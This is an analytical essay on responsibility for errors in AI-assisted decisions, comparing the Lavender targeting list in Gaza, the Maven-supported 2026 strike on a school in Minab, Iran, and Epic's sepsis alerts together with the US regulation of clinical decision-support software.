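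"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and courts judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. A defender of the Lavender procedure could argue that the army verified its targets by testing a sample. One officer said it wasn't worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

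But the sample could only show that about one name in ten was wrong. Someone had to look at the individuals to find out which ones, and checking their sex was close to useless for that. Article 57 would still require a further check, if one was feasible, even if Lavender was more accurate than a tired analyst, so the argument that people make mistakes too is incomplete.

More checking was probably feasible. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each, or about 23 eight-hour days for a hundred analysts. Trained analysts were surely in short supply. A listed man might be at home only briefly, but an analyst could have examined his file before anyone entered his name into the tracking software. The Patriot crew had only a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them, whereas the officers in Gaza were short of time largely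 because their superiors wanted more targets.

Some of that pressure may have come from political leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical analysis, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. A shortage of analysts is still a weak excuse for a 20-second check, because an army that cannot verify 37,000 people can list fewer.

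The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior fighter raises a separate legal problem, because attackers must weigh the expected civilian harm against the value of the particular target instead of applying a fixed number. The IDF says its procedures forbid such blanket approvals.

Andersin concludes that commanders need better technical knowledge of the software and enough time to verify its recommendations. She also warns that the reporting on Lavender is limited and hard to verify. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast, AI-assisted operations will gradually change what counts as reasonable, until commanders treat a very short check as normal.

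### Who answers for the threshold

If the military's rules are as it describes them, an analyst who approved a name after 20 seconds broke them and would be the obvious person to discipline. But the officers said their superiors had in effect told them to treat the list as an order. Punishing only the analyst would make that person a moral crumple zone. The analyst should still answer for ignoring anything the check did reveal, such as a child's voice on the phone.

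The commander who approved the list had more control. The usual legal route to a senior officer is command responsibility. Under the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This fits the Lavender case awkwardly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An officer who honestly believed that a listed man was a fighter may not have committed one, since the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. (Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough.)

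A more direct argument is that whoever sets the threshold is planning the attacks, and so has a duty under Article 57 to verify the targets. That person can't easily claim not to have known about the errors, because the sample had shown that one name in ten was wrong. However, failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the Court's treaty. The state is responsible for the failure and may owe reparations, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander intended an unlawful attack.

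One source told Abraham that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels."

The unit that built Lavender chose the training examples, and so defined in practice who counted as a Hamas operative. It should answer for including civil defence workers in those examples, and for whether it told commanders that the error rate would rise as the threshold fell. The unit is harder to hold responsible for the 20-second check or for bombing people at home, unless it also helped to set those rules.

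Commanders had a measured error rate before they approved the list, and they used it to justify less checking. The reviewing officers needed to know where the information on each person came from, particularly when someone had last confirmed who was carrying the phone, and they needed enough time to act on it. An investigator would now want a log of every change to the score threshold for the list, showing who made it and how many people it added.

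### Investigations and proceedings since 2024

In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was deliberate policy, and report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. The film adds many more witnesses, but it is not independent confirmation because Abraham wrote the original Lavender report and had already used some of the film's interviews in his articles.

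In June 2026, Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper that concluded the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak cites the same journalism for what is known about the data, so their legal conclusion also depends on the officers having told the truth.

Courts have done little to test those accounts. Owen (2026) reports in *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* that Israel had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since 7 October 2023. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, but the warrants mainly concerned the denial of food and other essentials to Gaza's population.

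The IDF says that it thoroughly examines "exceptional incidents", but these examinations are poorly suited to a list like this one. If the army expected one name in ten to be wrong, a strike on the wrong man was not exceptional, and an inquiry into that strike alone could find that everyone had followed procedure.

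## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence points to the United States, which was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Whereas Lavender reportedly misjudged who people were in Gaza, the American military in Minab was relying on an out-of-date record of a building, although an American analyst had noticed the change years earlier.

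### How the school stayed in the target records

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it more than ten years ago, according to a reconstruction by the AP news agency. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

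The conversion was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it. The school was also easy to find online. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

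American records still described the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. An American official similarly told AP that one analyst had recognised the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets never learned of it.

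The target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Before the war, the military therefore had good reason to expect errors of this kind, even if nobody knew about this one.

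### The strike and the death tolls

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., the teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father who lived nearby picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who told him their own father was coming. He heard the explosions about ten minutes later. AP's analysis of satellite images found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

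By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies, and they thought this was too low. Later counts differ:

| Who counted | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by AP | 168 | Most of the dead |
| UN rapporteurs' letter | At least 168 | No figure |

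Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has the best-documented count of the dead because it established their names. It says the total could be as high as 168. It also lists at least 95 wounded and attributes the deaths to at least two missiles. The UN mission's figures are identical, so they may not be a separate count.

The other figures need more caution. The prosecutor's breakdown in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) adds up to 155, not 156. The letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026) presents its figure of 168 as information received. CNN attributed a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, but 168 may be the total death toll rather than the number of children.

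### What Maven does with the data

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

According to Albergotti, Maven can also help staff rank the ways of hitting a target by factors such as the fuel needed and the choice of munition. Staff plan the strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. A commander then decides whether to attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

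Maven probably didn't discover the Minab site. Albergotti's sources said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff had selected in advance. It probably came from a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had compiled over decades and submitted to military lawyers. The sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

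Bloomberg's investigation in September gave Maven a larger role. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. The two accounts are compatible if Maven took an old entry from the list and put it in the first day's plan. In that case, the software would have repeated a human error, but it would also have recommended an attack based on a neglected record.

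Maven also draws on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti says that Claude scans and summarises documents for the platform. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, says that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may partly refer to the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once someone approves it.

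None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the file on the school. If it did, Claude could have flagged the 2019 note only with access to the tool that contained it. Amnesty International USA cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. A supplier that does not know how a customer uses its model is in a poor position to prevent or explain this kind of error.

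### Conflicting accounts of the cause

In his report of 18 March, Albergotti blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that intelligence analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Reviewers would also have looked at the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare the images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

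He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human team. That may be true of software that searches the internet and compares old images with new ones. But according to Bloomberg, the software the military used passed the site on with the wrong label.

In July, CNN placed more of the blame on senior officers. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, repeats the network's earlier finding that commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that flagged intelligence about potential targets in Iran as severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

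People who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role.

AP cites Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in late 2022. He said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office and that its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites stopped. He also said that while he worked there, people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. The cuts may have removed a chance to correct the list, but the problem existed before them.

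All these accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, and much of what they describe could be true at once. The most important difference is between the conduct described by CNN and by Bloomberg. Someone who trusted Maven too much, as Bloomberg reported, may never have thought about the age of the data. That would be automation bias, which calls for remedies including better training and design. A commander who saw a warning and approved the strike anyway, as CNN reported, took a known risk, which could justify discipline or a criminal investigation. Both may have happened, since CNN described senior commanders and Bloomberg described other staff as well.

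Albergotti's version puts most of the blame on the analysts who compile and check target lists, but the analyst who wrote the 2019 note had done that job correctly. Blaming analysts as a group would make a moral crumple zone of people who had no power to approve the strike, at least one of whom had tried to correct the record.

### The unpublished inquiry

After a significant strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. Cohen reports that staff completed the first two within a week of the Minab attack and found signs that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out more fully what happened. By early July, nobody had ordered this stage to begin.

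CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when the agency's analysis contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Another official disagreed, saying the Pentagon had intended an independent investigation to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

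A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted his findings in April. Central Command, which had commissioned the investigation, held on to the findings. The official who defended the process said it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential mistakes. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved in the strike, though other commanders still attacking Iran might have learned from them.

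Choosing an outside general gave the inquiry some independence, but the command under examination still controlled what happened to the report. The Vincennes inquiry had a similar weakness, but the Pentagon published the findings the same year. The Pentagon also accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

Congress has struggled to hold anyone accountable for the strike because it lacks the evidence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen Democratic senators had written to Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, to demand that the findings be published. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had received too little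 information.

Cooper had told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which stops short of accepting responsibility. Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published the report when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, and press accounts up to then do not identify anyone the military had disciplined over the strike.

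### The UN mission and recklessness

A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact. The mission rejected the possibility that a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring base had damaged the school.

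Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, and that recklessness was enough to count as wilfulness. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough, as they do in the Lavender case. A commander who knew the intelligence was severely out of date and attacked without checking it would fit the usual idea of recklessness much better than one who had no reason to doubt it. If CNN's account of the warnings is right, it is therefore important evidence for the mission's finding.

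The mission worked without American cooperation. Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House rejected the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

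The report is not legally binding, though international courts could use its findings. The mission also called for reparations. The United States could pay these and explain to the families what happened without first deciding which officer was most at fault.

### More AI checking after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

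A check against public listings might well have identified the Minab school. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building and an analyst removes that building from a strike plan, the building could reappear in the next plan unless someone also corrects its record in the database.

Civilian buildings should be rare among planned targets, so many of the new flags will probably be false alarms even if the checker is fairly accurate. Officers who see that most flags are false may learn to dismiss them, especially if their superiors want the list quickly. Some civilian buildings will get no flag, and staff who expect Maven to catch old data may be less likely to look for it themselves.

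Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of an operation afterwards. Without such checks, he argues, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. The missing third stage of the Minab assessment would have been one such check. Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them. If he is right, the officials who write the requirements share responsibility for the lack of these tools.

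### Maven's earlier use in Somalia and Syria

Evidence from Maven's early years gives little reason to assume that it reduces civilian harm. The military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published on 18 November, found that civilian harm there increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

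This does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest. Changes in the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the quality of casualty reporting could also affect a comparison over time. The official who led Maven's integration described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts, so the results might not apply elsewhere. The finding is better evidence against claims that AI targeting has already made war safer for civilians.

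Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which the data were current. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

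Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it. These men needed someone to check whether the vehicle posed a threat, and perhaps to wait. A rule against using old intelligence would not have protected them.

### Would an explanation or an age limit have saved the school?

An explanation of Maven's recommendation would probably not have saved the school. It could have cited the authoritative database's listing of the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and the building's location inside a military compound. Both statements would have accurately described the data, and they might have made the operator more confident. A fuller explanation would have helped only if it had included the age of the record or the conflicting evidence, and the useful part would then have been the data's provenance.

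Which date the display showed would also have mattered. Staff had reviewed the building several times, so a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuring. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the school's entrances and play area had appeared. A newer image might not have helped if the person looking at it accepted the old label. The operator needed to know when someone had last established what the building was for, and on what evidence.

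Even showing commanders the date of the intelligence might not have prevented the strike. If CNN is right, senior commanders had already been warned that the intelligence was old and approved the strikes anyway. A date helps a commander who is willing to act on it, but one in a hurry can dismiss it as easily as any other warning.

A rule blocking approval when the intelligence is old would have had a better chance. It would keep a fixed target from going to a commander until a named analyst had recently confirmed the target's current use by comparing older and newer images, searching public sources and looking for notes in other intelligence systems. A senior officer might be able to override the block, but would have to record a reason.

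The main objection is that this takes time. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 13 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, and trained people are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. But he said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

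Lack of time is as weak an excuse in Minab as it was in Gaza, because the school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to begin the war. Commanders could have removed unverified buildings from the first day's list and attacked other targets while analysts checked those buildings. The rule would need an exception for a missile launcher that might move within minutes, but the decision to attack one should depend on fresh observations anyway.

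The military already has a version of this check, called "target vetting", which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. Requiring it would be simpler than inventing a new procedure, although a hurried version would fail if it only confirmed what the database already contained.

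Before the war, the people planning the campaign could have checked a random 200 of the 1,000 sites to estimate how many records were wrong. The sample would have had only a one-in-five chance of including the school, but a high error rate should have led them to check the rest.

Hudson wants a different rule, under which grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. This rule could not have prevented the first strike, but it might have protected people near other wrongly listed buildings, because thousands more strikes followed after investigators began to suspect that the intelligence was out of date.

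A decision record could help separate the commanders' responsibility from Palantir's. The company can reasonably say that it did not create the military's record of the building, but it helped decide how Maven presented that record. If the databases contained warnings about old data and Maven did not display them, the designers and the officials who accepted the design bear some responsibility. The case against the commanders is much stronger if they dismissed warnings that appeared on the screen.

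## Sepsis alerts and the American rule that clinicians can review the basis

A hospital can usually establish within days whether a flagged patient was ill, so researchers have measured the errors of medical alerts far more precisely than those of Lavender or Maven. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, are among the best studied. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, therefore built a tool that monitors every patient and warns staff of possible sepsis.

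### How a score became an alert

Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the software scored each patient from 0 to 100, and it alerted a nurse or doctor when a score crossed a set threshold. The studies pooled in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) used low thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

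The model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple calculation that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. Anyone who had the weights could have worked out what had raised a particular score. The main obstacle for outsiders was that Epic treated the model as proprietary and kept it secret.

The inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection, so a score could rise after a doctor had noticed the problem and begun to treat it.

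### What the 2021 validation found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

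With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged the other 843, so 12% of its flags were correct, the figure Sánchez cites. Many of the correct flags were of little use, because only 183 of them, or about one in 38 of all flags, were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

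Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said the company's definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

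Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites discrimination figures from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the hospitals where it tested the model. Other hospitals had to test the model on their own patients to know how it would perform there, and many hospitals install such tools without doing so.

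### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

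Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The software stored its scores without showing them to staff, so the hospitals could count its errors before deciding whether to use it.

| Study | Version | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
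| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new model was better than the old one at all four health systems, but most of its flags were still wrong, largely because few patients have sepsis. The percentages count a flag as right if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. When only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts, 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold were right, so staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each such case.

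A score also means different things in different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a doctor who moves between hospitals could easily misread a score. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

Whether an alert is correct can also depend on how sepsis is defined. Among the same patients at Mass General Brigham, 5,832 cases met one common definition and 2,366 met another. This complicates any argument about whether a doctor should have acted on an alert.

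Neither study shows that the second version saves lives. Some of its measured accuracy may also reflect doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues used only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, discrimination fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar comparison. Reported results for other recent tools, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, have generally been better than those for Epic's, but the 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* warns that models that do well in research settings can perform inconsistently in ordinary hospitals.

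### Alert fatigue and the nurse's bind

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or unnecessary. It has the opposite effect to automation bias, but the same nurse can have both. She may dismiss a true alert because the last seven were false, and also worry less about a patient who has no alert. The second mistake is especially dangerous in the first hour of a visit, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new model's scores until a blood count is available. At the four health systems, this left 10% to 30% of sepsis patients without a usable score before their sepsis began.

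Suppose the nurse dismisses an alert and the patient dies of sepsis. The hospital's log records when the alert appeared and when she closed it. Checking the patient might have taken ten minutes. At Mass General Brigham, staff would have had to review about nine flagged visits to find one case of sepsis, or roughly an hour and a half of work. Under the Learned Hand test, that is a small burden for a good chance of saving a life, and the nurse looks negligent. Researchers have used mock juries to study how jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI, but even without that evidence, a dismissed alert clearly makes the case harder to defend.

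But the same argument applies to every other alert. The threshold behind the Mass General Brigham figures in the table would have flagged about 42,000 visits in 24 weeks, or 250 a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 42 hours of staff time every day. A group of nine hospitals could hire people to do that, but a nurse with several other patients can't find the time by trying harder. She also couldn't safely treat everyone the software flagged, which in the Michigan study would have meant giving sepsis treatment in more than 6,000 stays without sepsis.

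Repeated alerts make the problem worse. Software that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day, and each could trigger an alert if the patient stays above the threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours, which allows at most three a day. The rule greatly reduced alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false, and a patient who gets worse during those eight hours will not trigger a new alert.

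Managers choose the alert threshold, the silencing rule and the number of staff, so the hospital should answer for a workload that no nurse could manage. This doesn't excuse a nurse who ignored obvious symptoms. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the log for the whole shift, including how many alerts the nurse received and how many proved right. The dead patient's alerts alone would make the nurse look more careless than she was.

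The hospital has less excuse than the nurse for not knowing the model's error rate, because it has the records needed to measure that rate and can first run the model without showing staff the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. Epic should answer for the model's design, including the use of antibiotics as an input, and for how it described the model's accuracy to customers.

### The bargain in section 520(o)(1)(E)

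Whether a regulator must look at such software depends partly on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Devices come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose requirements can include review before sale. The agency explains how it reads the section in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

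1. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. Software that highlights a suspicious area on an X-ray fails.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly fails. So does software that is meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.
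4. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion is the most important because, through it, Congress let the clinician's check replace the regulator's. This is reasonable when the clinician can make that check. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease by comparing a patient's record with published guidelines. A doctor can read the guideline's conditions for each treatment and see whether the patient meets them.

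Sepsis alerts are not exempt from device regulation. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. TechTarget reported that the agency took the same view of sepsis prediction tools in its 2022 guidance. But the guidance is not binding and does not name products, so a hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed the alert on its wards.

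### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The comparison below draws on the 2022 edition of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and on a law firm's summary of it, C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The FDA replaced that edition on 6 January 2026.

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
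| Time-critical decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |
| Sepsis alarm | A device | A device |

The change on single recommendations is the most important for developers. In 2022 the FDA worried that one specific answer would encourage automation bias more than a list. It now accepts, for example, a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Such a program is still legally a device. The FDA has only said that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, so it could change its policy without an act of Congress.

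A developer will often be the first to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate, which is a weak point because the developer benefits from the answer. A doctor who sees a single drug on the screen also has less reason to consider alternatives.

The new policy does not benefit software for urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit, but it becomes a focus of FDA oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA moved this time limit from the third criterion to the fourth, where it fits better because clinicians need time to review the basis for a recommendation.

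On 29 January the FDA replaced the 6 January version, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. The agency called this a minor correction, and the policy did not change.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies survived. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

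The 2026 guidance still recommends substantial disclosure. Developers should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods if these also let a clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations.

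### The disclosure rule for health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, required disclosures about sepsis alerts whether or not they were medical devices. ONC (2024), which oversees the certification of health-record software, issued the rule in January 2024. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

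From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, the data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

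In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called AI "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports two reasons for the proposal, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC issued its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. As Landi (2026) describes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, it was much narrower than the proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But it still eliminated the model cards and the duty to manage risks.

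The final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report to Congress. As of early December 2026, the disclosure requirements therefore remain formally in force, but only for a few more weeks.

ONC may well be right that few nurses or doctors read the cards. The people choosing software for a hospital had time to read them and were probably more likely to do so. The cards still had limits, because one for the first Epic model would presumably have given Epic's own accuracy figures, which were much better than Michigan's. But the hospital could have tested those figures, and would have had a reason to complain if its own results were worse.

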